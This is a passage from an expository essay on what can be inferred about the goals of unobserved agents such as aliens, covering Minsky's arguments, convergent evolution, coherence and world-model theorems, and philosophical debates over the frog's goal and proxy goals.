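We can also start from the problems an alien has to solve. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) based his hope that we could converse with aliens on two arguments about species that can build spaceships or send messages between stars.

The first argument, "economics", is that a mind has limited space, time and materials, and must use them well. If a scene has 50 features, each present or absent, there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible scenes. A creature that treated each scene as a whole would almost never see the same one twice, so it could learn very little from experience. If it divides scenes into objects, it can apply what it learns about an object whenever that object reappears. Symbols for causes help it predict what its actions will change. Symbols for goals help it spend its time well, by letting it break a hard problem into easier subgoals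 and check its progress. Minsky expects aliens to have symbols for objects, causes and goals because these are easy to evolve and no alternative seems to be.

The second argument, "sparseness", is that a mind searching through simple ideas will keep finding the same few. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow tested this on Turing machines, which are minimal computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a short list of rules. They listed the possible machines, starting with the smallest, and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most of the others soon got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. Any machine that counted in a very different way would have been much more complicated, so a search from simple to complex would find ordinary counting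 long before it.

It is also hard to change arithmetic slightly. As a child, Minsky tried to invent numbers with three signs instead of plus and minus, but every attempt either broke arithmetic or lost the signs. If we try to leave out the number 4, we have to rename so many other numbers that we end up with ordinary arithmetic under different names. If we declare that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 equals 0 and 4 + 5 equals 3, which is useless for counting. Minsky explains that few short sets of rules exist, and each has a vast number of consequences. If we alter one consequence slightly, usually no short set of rules would produce the altered version.

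Minsky calls his arguments "very weak", which seems right for anything beyond arithmetic. The experiment covered a few thousand machines in one notation. Another notation would order them differently, though counting would probably still appear early in most of them. He only suspects that objects, causes and goals are isolated in the same way as numbers, and he expects sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in many ways. He grants that both arguments may apply only to minds still concerned with survival and control of their surroundings. We may be unable to understand what much older civilizations care about, though even they might still keep accounts of space and time.

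If Minsky is right, aliens have goals and think about them, but we can't infer from this what those goals are. His claim that we could converse with aliens assumes that they "are motivated to cooperate", and neither argument gives us a reason to think they are.

### Behaviour and motives

Two groups of predictions go further and cover what aliens do and feel. In a 2021 Quanta Magazine interview, *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien*, the Cambridge zoologist Arik Kershenbaum compares alien behaviour with flight. An animal can travel through air or water by jumping, floating or using a wing to generate lift. Birds, bats, pterosaurs and insects all evolved wings separately because physics allows so few other ways to fly. Kershenbaum thinks evolution imposes similar limits on social life.

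Some of Kershenbaum's claims do follow from natural selection. Animals on any planet will cooperate if both sides benefit and neither does better by cheating. But much of the cooperation on Earth is between relatives, and Kershenbaum points out that we don't know what aliens have instead of genes. Alien kinship may work differently, and so alien societies may too.

He also reasons backwards from technology. A species that builds a radio telescope has to exchange many ideas, so it needs something like language, and its ancestors must have gained from being curious and communicative long before telescopes existed. This is more informative than reasoning from survival alone, because few animals could perform a function as demanding as building a telescope. He then argues that singing and storytelling helped our ancestors to bond and pass on information, and would probably do the same for aliens.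 But this assumes that aliens bond the way humans do. According to passages quoted in *A Zoologist’s Guide to Our Past*, a review of his book, Kershenbaum also considers it very likely that aliens have families and pets, and read and write books, although only one of the millions of species that selection has produced on Earth writes books.

Todd and Miller (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, predict how aliens would search for good things, avoid bad ones, and show off. Their case is strongest for search. Food and mates usually come in patches, partly because living things reproduce near where they are, and moving between patches takes energy. An animal therefore has to decide when to leave a patch that is running out. According to the *marginal value theorem*, the best time to leave is when the patch's rate of return falls below the average for the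 whole environment, including travel.

Suppose a berry patch yields 10 berries in the first minute, then 6, 4, 2 and 1, and the walk to the next patch takes three minutes. An animal that stays one minute gets 10 berries in four minutes, or 2.5 a minute. Its average is 3.2 if it stays two minutes, 3.33 if it stays three, and 3.14 if it stays four. It should leave after the third minute, because the fourth would bring only 2 berries, fewer than its average. The calculation doesn't depend on what the animal is or what it eats, so it should also hold for a foraging alien. Selection will favour any rule of thumb that comes close, such as leaving after a certain time without finding food.

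Todd and Miller add that evolution often reuses old mechanisms for new tasks. People who try to name as many animals as they can tend to list several big cats, run out, and switch to pets or farm animals, much as a forager leaves a depleted patch. In one experiment, people who stayed longer in each patch during a spatial search also stayed longer with each puzzle in a word game. If human thought grew out of foraging, alien thought may also retain traits from foraging. An intelligent alien might hoard ideas as its ancestors hoarded food, even though sharing an idea doesn't use it up. However, the evidence for reuse comes from the brains of animals on Earth, where dopamine seems to guide both spatial and mental search, and evolution elsewhere may have had different mechanisms to reuse.

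Todd and Miller's other two predictions, disgust and showing off, depend on more assumptions. Large organisms everywhere probably have parasites, which breed faster and adapt quickly, so some way of avoiding infection should be common. Todd and Miller infer that intelligent aliens feel disgust, first at rot and disease, and later at bad mates, bad behaviour and bad ideas. But disgust is only one way to avoid infection, and a creature with a better immune system or a thick shell might not need it. The extension to bad ideas is their own proposal, even for humans. They also argue that choosy mates favour signals that use up resources and are hard to fake, and that intelligence may have evolved through competition to impress mates. This requires sexual reproduction and careful choice of mates. Todd and Miller give reasons to expect both in intelligent species, but we have observed them only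 on Earth.

How aliens would act on these motives is even less certain. Todd and Miller expect prudent aliens to reveal almost nothing about themselves, perhaps only some prime numbers, for fear of attracting predators, and they want a worldwide moratorium on sending messages from Earth. Minsky also began with creatures that manage scarce resources, but he hoped for a friendly exchange about mathematics and trade. They disagree because they make different assumptions about how much humans and aliens can gain from each other and how dangerous strangers are.

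A species' past could determine such matters in ways we can't guess. Jerome Barkow, in Cato Unbound's *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology* (2014), imagines aliens whose ancestors became intelligent while fighting a rival species rather than other bands of their own. They might feel automatic hostility to every other intelligent species and regard peace with one as insane. They might even search for aliens with radio telescopes, as we do, but to find enemies, and we couldn't infer that motive from the telescopes alone.

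### Replaying the tape of life

Stephen Jay Gould expected that if we rewound the tape of life by 600 million years and let it run again, the result would be completely different. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) describes his reasoning. The Cambrian seas held a great variety of body plans, only a few of which survived. Gould saw no obvious superiority in the survivors, so extinction seemed to him a matter of chance. If *Pikaia*, a small Cambrian animal, had died out, there might have been no vertebrates. Simon Conway Morris, by contrast, believes that evolution repeatedly arrives at the same solutions. He even expects trees to be green if the tape runs again, because no molecule does chlorophyll's job better.

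There is a lot of evidence that similar traits evolve independently. At least 49 separate animal lineages have evolved organs that detect light, and each of the six main types has evolved at least five times. Thirteen Australian marsupials have counterparts among placental mammals elsewhere, including a wolf, an anteater and a flying squirrel. George McGhee predicts that any large, fast swimmer in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa will look much like a porpoise.

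Some examples support Gould's side. *Alternative Pathways in Astrobiology* (Chandru, Potiszil and Jia, 2024) mentions kangaroos, which eat plants like many other large mammals but move by hopping, and the platypus, which has no close relatives. Marsupials never evolved powered flight, though placental mammals did, in bats. Mitochondria, the genetic code and an intelligence that can ask where it came from each arose once or a very few times. The first organisms to take each of these steps may have prevented others from doing so, or the steps may be so unlikely that they never happen on most planets.

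We can't use a list of repeated traits to estimate how often a trait evolves when it would be useful, because nobody keeps a list of the lineages that would have benefited from it but never evolved it. Orgogozo also warns that biologists tend to choose striking cases first and look for a shared cause afterwards. For example, snow fleas are black, so white fur on animals that live in snow is weaker evidence of selection for camouflage than it first appears.

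Kershenbaum says that a replay would differ in many ways but repeat whatever physics or the rules of evolution constrain. That is sensible, but it doesn't tell us which traits are constrained. How predictable a trait is depends partly on how precisely we describe it. Orgogozo gives the example of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Strands of 30 units built from only two of RNA's four letters have more than a billion possible sequences but fold into only about a thousand shapes, so a shape is much easier to predict than a sequence. In the yeast experiments, too, fitness was far more predictable than mutations. Likewise, it is safer to predict that aliens gather resources than that they keep pets, which is a more specific trait. Lobkovsky and Koonin (2012), in *Replaying the Tape of Life*, find that repeatability also depends on circumstances, especially the strength of selection and how many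 different mutations would help.

The philosopher Russell Powell raises a more serious difficulty for arguments from convergence. Lineages that inherited the same biological machinery from a common ancestor are not independent trials, even if that ancestor lacked the trait in question. Aphids, gall midges and spider mites all acquired the ability to make carotenoid pigments by taking in genes from fungi. Orgogozo explains that this was possible because all three already had a similar metabolism, which supplied the raw materials for making the pigments. In mosquitoes, a single change in one protein gives strong resistance to a common class of insecticide. The five species that have evolved it needed to change only one DNA letter. Twelve others have not evolved it, and they would have needed two changes because their DNA encodes the same part of the protein with a different sequence.

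Statistics gives an idea of how much this could matter. If we observe n lineages, and the outcomes in any two of them have a correlation of ρ because of what they inherited in common, then for estimating how often a trait evolves, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent lineages. With n = 49 and ρ = 0.5, that is 49/25, or about two. Adding more lineages from Earth hardly helps, since the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two in this case. Nobody knows the right value of ρ for eyes or intelligence, and it is presumably lower for traits that depend mostly on physics, such as streamlining. But a long list of convergent animals may contain much less information about other planets than it seems to.

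Kershenbaum answers a simpler version of this objection. He says the common ancestor of humans and octopuses was "a little slime ball" and nearly all of its descendants are unintelligent, so humans and octopuses must have become intelligent separately. He is right that neither inherited intelligence, but both evolved brains made of nerve cells, which that ancestor very probably had. We don't know how often intelligence evolves on planets without anything like nerve cells.

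Chandru and colleagues conclude that only data from extraterrestrial life can settle the debate between contingency and convergence. Until we have such data, Powell's point should lower our confidence that aliens feel disgust or tell stories more than it lowers our confidence in the marginal value theorem, because we can work out when a forager should leave a patch without having seen any foragers, provided that its food comes in patches.

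### Aliens that somebody made

These predictions concern aliens that evolved. Levin and colleagues allow for aliens that an evolved species designed, and Todd and Miller limit their predictions to minds that have not yet begun to redesign themselves or build artificial ones. That limit could exclude the aliens we eventually meet. Robin Hanson argues in *A Zoologist’s Guide to Our Past* that we will probably not meet expanding aliens for about a billion years, and that natural selection of the familiar, short-sighted kind will stop mattering to us within the next thousand. If other species develop similarly, the aliens we meet will have spent many millions of years redesigning themselves. Hanson accepts that they probably once had something like sex, predators, social life and language, but he sees no reason why they should still have child care, pets and books.

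Kershenbaum replied that he is a zoologist and had kept his expectations about such aliens to a single chapter. An excerpt from his book, published in Nautilus as *How Intelligent Could Life Be Without Natural Selection?*, discusses which constraints would remain if foresight replaced selection. A robot gazelle that knew longer legs were better could build them, but resources would still be limited, a design that was better in one way would often be worse in another, and copying would sometimes go wrong. The robots would also have to deal with one another. The excerpt mentions Nick Bostrom's suggestion that artificial minds could share information so efficiently that they would have no use for antlers or birdsong. Kershenbaum answers that if an individual benefits from exploiting others, some will do so, however intelligent they all are.

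These constraints are real, and Minsky's economics applies to machines as much as to animals, but they are much weaker than the ones we began with. A manufactured alien need not consist of formerly separate creatures or pass through a bottleneck, and its designer need not include disgust or a preference for clever mates. To predict its goals from evolution, we need a further premise about how it acquired them. Its makers may have successfully given it their own goals, and it may have kept them, in which case the makers' evolutionary past is still informative. Or the machines may copy themselves, vary and compete, so that selection starts again, but favours whatever works for machines that run on starlight rather than for animals that face predators and parasites. Neither has to happen. A civilization might build a single machine to look after its records, which never copies itself and still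 has whatever goals its designers specified a million years ago.

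## Whether a successful agent must have goals at all

The self-copying probe that followed the brightest light succeeded without wanting anything, but the predictions about aliens depended on the assumption that an intelligent alien wants something. Before we ask which goal lies behind a function, we should ask whether success requires goals at all, or the things that usually go with them, such as consistent preferences, a memory and beliefs about the world.

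### What a selection theorem claims

A selection theorem describes the structure an agent must have to perform well enough to survive a given kind of selection. Wentworth, who introduced the term in *Selection Theorems*, wants to use such theorems to learn what an agent's main components are, what passes between them, and how they correspond to the physical agent. A theorem usually assumes some of these answers, often without stating them, and derives others.

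*Coherence theorems* are the best-known example. They assume that an agent deals with the world only through bets with outcomes listed in advance, and that it never follows a *dominated* strategy, meaning one that another strategy beats in at least one possible case and equals in all the rest. Wentworth takes them to show that the agent behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function and maximized expected utility. This leaves open whether anything inside the agent corresponds to the probabilities or the utility function.

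A selection theorem can leave out the selection process and describe only the best possible agents, most of the best agents, or "broad" optima, which are roughly designs whose close variants also do well and which a blind search is therefore likely to find. These can differ greatly. For example, most of the deadliest gopher traps were cluttered with useless wire, so a theorem about the neatest of them would have misled anyone predicting what the breeding program would produce. Real survivors are also seldom optimal, so we can learn about them from a theorem about optimal agents only if an agent that performs slightly worse than the best must also differ only slightly from it in structure.

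A betting game shows how much the kind of selection matters. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and agents can repeatedly stake any share of their money on heads at even odds. Staking everything gives the highest average wealth, but after 20 rounds only about one agent in 27,000 has any money left. According to the *Kelly criterion*, which Wentworth counts as a selection theorem, the agents that do best in the long run bet as though they were maximizing the expected logarithm of their money. Here that means staking 20% each time, which leaves a typical agent with about 7.5 times its original money after 100 rounds. If we knew that a population had survived thousands of rounds of this game, we could predict its stakes fairly well, but not what its members wanted the money for.

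### A money pump

The usual argument for consistent preferences is the *money pump*. Suppose a probe has stored 100 units of energy and is choosing between three stars to settle at. It prefers the red star to the white one, the white to the blue, and the blue to the red, and it will use one unit to move to a star it prefers. It starts at the red star, moves to the blue (99 units left), then to the white (98), and then back to the red (97). Each move followed the probe's preferences, but it is back where it started with three fewer units. If making a copy takes 50 units, then after 17 rounds the probe has 49 and can no longer copy itself, while a probe that stayed at the red star still has 100.

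No utility function fits these preferences, because red would need a higher number than white, white a higher number than blue, and blue a higher number than red. Selection will tend to remove probes with such preferences, as long as all three stars are within reach.

But this is far from proof that survivors maximize expected utility. The loss depends on the probe acting on each preference regardless of what it did before. If the same probe had a rule against returning to a star it had left, it would lose at most two units. And a probe with no cycle in its preferences may still have no preference between some options, or treat risks in ways that no utility function can represent.

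### Objections to the coherence argument

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the longer version of the argument. Agents that don't maximize expected utility are open to sure losses, optimization penalizes sure losses, and so we can represent any sufficiently optimized agent as maximizing expected utility. Tarsney is sceptical and refers to criticism by Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. (He assumes expected utility maximization anyway, as an account of how agents choose means, which is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.)

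Thornley argues that no theorem proves the usual conclusion about optimized agents. The classical theorems assume that an agent's preferences obey certain rules, and derive a utility function from those rules. To prove the conclusion, we would have to show that every agent that breaks a rule is liable to follow a dominated strategy.

One of the rules is *completeness*, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose a probe wants both energy and star maps but has no view about how many maps a unit of energy is worth. It can have:

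- X: 10 units of energy and 5 maps
- X−: 9 units of energy and 5 maps
- Y: 4 units of energy and 8 maps

Consider a probe that prefers X to X−, which is X with one less unit of energy, and has no preference between Y and either of them. This lack of preference can't be indifference, because a utility function would then have to give Y the same number as both X and X−, which would make X and X− equal. A careless probe could swap X for Y and then Y for X−, losing a unit of energy for nothing. The probe can avoid this loss without having a utility function if it never accepts an option worse than one it has already given up.

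Bales questions whether artificial agents would avoid exploitation. Selection removes a weakness only if the agent's circumstances make it harmful. If the blue star is too far away for any probe to reach, the cycle does the probes no harm and can persist as long as they do. The same is true of a software agent with circular preferences if nobody ever offers it the series of trades that would exploit them.

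The conclusion may also be empty. If utility can depend on an agent's whole history, we can assign 1 to the wandering probe's exact tour and 0 to every other history, which makes the probe a utility maximizer. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that we may be able to fit a utility function and a set of beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. The coherence theorems avoid this only by limiting what utility can depend on. A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly noted that coherence arguments need an extra assumption, for example that there is some resource, like money, that the agent doesn't value for its own sake. If the probe valued spending energy for its own sake, its tour would not have been a loss.

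### What survives the objections

Selection partly answers the charge of emptiness, because we can measure waste by how many copies an agent leaves. A probe that tours the stars leaves fewer copies whether or not it regards the energy as wasted. We can therefore expect the survivors of long selection not to waste energy in the situations their ancestors often met. This prediction is only about function, though, so the probe that follows the brightest light also satisfies it.

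Wentworth responds to the problem of incomplete preferences by allowing an agent more than one utility function. A probe must remember the options it has given up in order to follow the rule about them. This memory is an internal state, and many coherence arguments tacitly assume that the agent has none. Wentworth argues that once we allow for internal state, the undominated strategies are those that are *Pareto-optimal* over several utilities, meaning that no alternative is better by one utility without being worse by another.

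We can picture the probe with the maps as a committee of two, one member counting energy and the other counting maps, each with a veto over any trade. It refuses to trade X for Y or Y for X, but always trades X− for X. Nobody can pump this committee, although it has no exchange rate between energy and maps. Wentworth had the idea after he tried and failed to apply coherence theorems to financial markets. He also thinks the assumptions behind the existing theorems are too strong to fit humans, and notes that agents trained by machine learning often have internal state as well.

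If this is right, unobserved agents are harder to predict. Two committees with the same members can end up with different holdings because they started with different ones. As with the jaws of wrasses, we would need to know an agent's starting point as well as the pressure on it.

### Does success require a model of the world?

Another group of theorems concerns beliefs. A *world model*, in the sense these theorems use, is whatever allows an agent to predict what its actions will bring about. (The term is loose elsewhere. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions uses that range from learned simulators to models that generate video.)

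The oldest result is the *good regulator theorem*, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) explains that the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, meaning that it always responds to the same state in the same way. This is weaker than the usual summary, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, because the function could be constant. For example, a wedge that holds a door shut responds identically to every gust of wind, so we learn very little about the wind by studying the wedge.

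Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision with a known utility function. The decision doesn't affect the thing it is about, just as a diagnosis doesn't change which disease the patient has. The environment then changes, and the agent is told how. The agent's *regret* is how far its expected utility falls short of the best it could have achieved. They proved that if regret is zero under a very large set of such changes, we can reconstruct the full network of causes behind the agent's utility from its decisions, in all but a few finely tuned environments. If regret is small, we can reconstruct an approximation whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

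The method is to find the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor scores a point for each correct diagnosis, and we want to find p, the share of patients she believes are infected. We tell her that contaminated water has certainly infected a randomly chosen fraction λ of them, while the rest are like her usual patients. The chance that a patient is infected is now λ + (1 − λ)p, so she should switch from guessing "healthy" to guessing "infected" when this reaches one half. If she switches at λ = 0.375, then p = 0.125/0.625 = 0.2. By changing other variables in the same way, we can work out which of them cause which.

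The assumptions are strong, since few agents do well under every possible change to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal a less complete model. They also think the restriction to decisions with no effect on the environment is mostly there to simplify the proofs.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues dropped that restriction. In their theorem the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what each action leads to never change. The agent sees the state fully and doesn't act at random. We can give it any goal that consists of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If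 P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then we can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The guarantee therefore gets tighter as the agent becomes more reliable and can handle longer sequences. For a probability of 0.2 and an agent that achieves 80% of the best possible success rate, the model's error is at most 0.063 if the agent can handle 101 subgoals, and half that if it can handle 401. Even an agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate must contain a model with an error of at most 0.063 if it maintains that rate on sequences of 801 subgoals. The guarantee is less useful for rare events, because a model with an error of a few percentage points can miss them completely.

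To extract the model, we give the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot knows that a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. It succeeds if it presses a green button and the door then opens on at most r of ten pushes, or if it presses a red button and the door then opens on more than r. When r is 6, red is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success. When r is 7, green is better, with a 62% chance. An optimal robot therefore switches from red to green when r reaches 7, which tells us that its model puts the chance of the door opening on each push between about 65% and 74%. We learn this from which button it presses, without looking inside it or waiting for it to push the door.

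Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learnt to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to *myopic* agents, which care only about what happens immediately after their next action. These agents can be optimal without any model that we could recover, because to reach a goal in one step, an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. The light-following probe could be myopic.

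The theorem establishes that an agent's *policy*, the rule that maps situations and goals to actions, contains the same information as a model would. It does not establish that the agent uses a model to plan, because a policy could be a vast table of what to do in every case and still contain that information.

### Extensions in 2026

Three papers from 2026 relax the assumptions, and also make it clearer where the results stop.

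In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, provided they achieve more than half the best possible success rate. He also showed that far fewer goals are enough for agents that don't randomize, because each goal needs to offer only two alternatives.

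Cifuentes finds the result for hidden states counterintuitive because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the goals concern the real states and have no deadline. After its first choice, an agent can succeed as often as possible by wandering at random, and it may achieve a goal without noticing. It only needs to know which of the two alternatives is more likely. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false, and that an agent whose goals concern only what it observes doesn't need to know the underlying world. Both points matter for unobserved agents, because natural selection penalizes delay and an animal may seek a taste or a feeling of warmth rather than any state of the world.

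*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average and reduces prediction to betting. If an event has an 80% chance, an agent that bets on it wins 80% of the time and one that bets against it wins 20%, so the wrong bet loses three quarters of the possible success. If an agent loses only 3% of the possible success on such bets, it must be choosing wrongly at most 4% of the time. Suppose the agent sees the same thing after two histories, but the best bet after one is the opposite of the best bet after the other. If its memory doesn't distinguish the histories, it has to treat them alike and will do badly after at least one. To keep its regret (the share of possible success it loses) low, the agent must therefore remember the difference.

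Success at betting requires an agent to have only what the bets test. Nayebi proved that even perfect answers to simple yes-or-no bets may not determine the agent's predictions, since an agent bets the same way whether the chance is 60% or 90%. To find the probability it assigns, we have to offer bets against lotteries with many different odds.

Nayebi draws some bolder conclusions. An agent that faces changing conditions must keep track of which condition it is in, and he compares such internal variables to simple functional counterparts of emotion, but makes no claim about feelings. He also argues that agents that face groups of distinct tests will be modular. He proves only that their memory must retain what each group of tests requires, and a single store that mixes this information together could do that as well as separate modules. Two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tests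 must also have memories that we can translate exactly into each other, provided that neither makes any distinction the tests don't require. This gives some support to the idea that neural networks converge, but the proviso is demanding, and evolved agents have plenty of surplus structure.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) considers an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. Suppose two mazes contain an identical-looking fork, and food lies to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach the fork remembering something that distinguishes the mazes. If one turn were good enough in both, the agent wouldn't need that memory. The paper also shows that we can decode how the environment responds to actions from the agent's memory, but only if the memory already contains enough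 information to evaluate a rich set of additional one-step goals.

### Which structures performance forces

How much of this applies to an agent nobody has observed depends on how many different things it had to do well. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have needed world models just to reach the right place on the first attempt, when failure could kill them. This would explain much about the evolution of intelligence, but only if animals' lives tested them on enough different tasks, which no theorem can establish. A species that builds radio telescopes must carry out long plans of many kinds with materials that behave in different ways, so we can be fairly confident that it remembers what matters to its choices and that its policy contains accurate information about what its actions do. We have less reason to think that it has a single utility function, and we can't infer from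 its success alone that it plans as we do. The probe that only has to find the brightest light may not even need a memory.

We can't learn what an agent values from any of these results. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the experimenter chooses the goal and derives a model of the agent's world from that goal and the agent's behaviour. The researchers contrast this with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the goal from an agent's behaviour and a model of its world. When the agent is unobserved, we have no behaviour to start from. The more goals an agent could pursue successfully, the more certain we can be that it understands its world, but the less we can learn from its abilities about which of those goals is its own.

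## Why performing a function does not settle which goal lies behind it

A hungry frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Suppose that in its pond 99% of these things are flies and the rest are drifting seeds. The frog's goal could be to catch flies, to catch food, or to catch small, dark, moving things. Suppose three frogs each have one of these goals, and 1,000 of these things drift past each frog. If the first two frogs can tell flies from seeds, they catch 990 flies each. The third also catches 990 flies, but swallows ten seeds as well.

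If eating a seed wastes a hundredth of the energy in a fly, the third frog is worse off by a tenth of a fly. That difference could matter over thousands of generations, but only if recognizing flies has no drawback for the other frogs. If they take a moment longer to look and one fly in 200 escapes as a result, they catch about 985 flies, and the third frog, which snaps at everything, does best. Selection for feeding well therefore barely distinguishes the three goals, and where it does, it may favour the one we would not have expected.

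If the frogs were moved to a pond with no flies, where dark seeds drift past and pale worms lie still on the mud, they would behave differently from one another. The frog that wants food would eat the worms, the frog that wants flies would wait and go hungry, and the frog that wants small dark moving things would eat the seeds. If we knew only that their ancestors had fed well in the first pond, we could not have predicted which frog would do what.

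### One frog, three descriptions

These three frogs differ internally, but philosophers have argued for decades about a single, ordinary frog whose eye and brain biologists understand fairly well. According to *teleosemantic* theories, what a mental state is about depends on the biological function of the systems that produce or use it. Philosophers dispute whether the state that triggers the frog's tongue is about flies, food, or small dark moving things.

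Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle which goal lies behind a function. If flies and small dark moving things always go together in the frog's pond, then snapping at one is as adaptive as snapping at the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the standard reply that selection is *for* a property only if that property helped cause the trait's success. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they are for pumping because only the pumping kept our ancestors alive.

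The reply works for noises but not for frogs. The fly's small, dark, moving appearance triggered the snap, and its nutrients made the snap worthwhile, so both helped cause the frog's success. Functions often form chains like this. A gene might change the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, which lets its blood take up more oxygen. The antelope can then climb to richer pasture, which makes it healthier and more attractive to mates. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, and we can pick any of them as "the" function.

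Ruth Millikan argues that the state that makes a frog snap means "frog food", because snapping helped ancestral frogs only when there was food in front of them. Karen Neander argues that it means something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eye doesn't respond to nutrients and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. Nicholas Agar combines the two into "small, dark, moving food". David Papineau thinks there may be no fact about what the state means in animals that lack separate beliefs and desires. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that the existing accounts all fail to solve the problem and proposes another.

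We can learn something about forecasting from Paul Pietroski's disagreement with Millikan's theory of meaning without taking a side. Pietroski invented a species called the kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red and enjoy it. The mutants climb a hill every morning to look at something red, such as the rising sun. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutants survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state that red causes in the kimu means roughly that there are fewer snorf this way. Pietroski objects that the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and that they would eagerly walk up to a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading because escaping predators is a better reason to climb a hill than watching a sunrise. She is right that it's a better reason, but it doesn't explain why the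 kimu would walk up to the flag.

We can learn from selection that the kimu gained safety, but to predict what they will do around a red flag, we need to know that they respond to red. Similarly, Bergman notes that a stray air-gun pellet might well trigger the frog's inner state, although nobody would say the state is about pellets. The frog will snap at the pellet whatever we decide the state is about.

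### When an animal has a goal

A stricter question is whether the frog has any goal at all. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, separates the goal of a behaviour from its function. Some freshwater plankton swim up and down each day, following the light. This probably helps them avoid predators, but if the behaviour has a goal, it is to reach a certain level of light. An experimenter can show this with a lamp, which the plankton follow whether or not it leads them to safety.

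Okasha concludes that behaviour leaves the goal "heavily underdetermined". Philosophers once hoped to define goals by behaviour alone, so that a process has a goal if it reaches the same end from many starting points and recovers when pushed off course. But a marble released anywhere in a bowl also returns to the bottom, and it has no goal. A salmon swimming towards its home stream does have one, even if the stream has dried up and the salmon never arrives. Okasha thinks the most promising way to make goals objective is to look for an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. The animal might, for example, compare this state with its actual situation and act to reduce the difference.

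Clever behaviour is weak evidence of such a state. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it, and they appear to scan the terrain before setting out. Experiments revealed no planning, however. At each moment the spider picks a direction using a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view, and the rule happens to take it along the most direct route.

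Rats do better on one well-known test. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and then the experimenter makes the food unattractive to it. If the rat stops pressing, it was pressing because it wanted the food, whereas if it continues, the pressing is a habit. Anthony Dickinson, who proposed the test, also requires that the animal can learn which action causes which reward, and he argues that rats meet both conditions. Okasha thinks the learning condition is too strict, and he doubts that any explicit list of criteria will remove the need for judgement.

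These tests require access to the animal. We can't devalue the food or move the lamp for an agent we haven't observed, so we have to reason from how difficult the function is to perform. A rule about horizontal lines would not be enough to build a radio telescope, but a simple rule might be enough to gather energy.

Biologists also attribute goals to animals in a looser way. They say, for example, that worker honeybees eat one another's eggs because they want the queen's offspring to grow up. No one thinks the bees want this. Okasha defends the practice as useful, but only where the organism has what he calls *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits all evolved because they contributed to the same overall end.

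Before we infer the goals of a whole agent from the process that shaped it, we need some assurance that nothing inside the agent has been evolving for its own benefit. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy all sperm with a Y chromosome. The male produces far fewer viable sperm, but a larger share of those that remain carry the genes. Similarly, an ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, as the fluke's life cycle requires. Selection explains this behavior by its benefit to the fluke, not to the ant.

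### Proxy goals

Humans certainly have goals, and we know that selection for leaving descendants shaped them. Yet few people want as many descendants as possible, while nearly everyone wants sweet food, status and sex. These are *proxy goals*, final goals that produced the selected function in past conditions without being identical to it. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and the desire for sex led to children whether or not anyone had them in mind.

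Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, explain that natural selection built our desires to fit conditions that recurred in the past. A desire that still serves reproduction does so because present conditions resemble past ones in the relevant respects. Foragers, for example, leave a berry patch at close to the best time because they inherited mechanisms that worked in earlier patches. The mathematics of the best time does not explain their behaviour by itself. Tooby and Cosmides accept that minds contain systems that pursue goals, but they reject the step from "evolution favours fitness" to "organisms pursue fitness" because it confuses the process of selection with its products.

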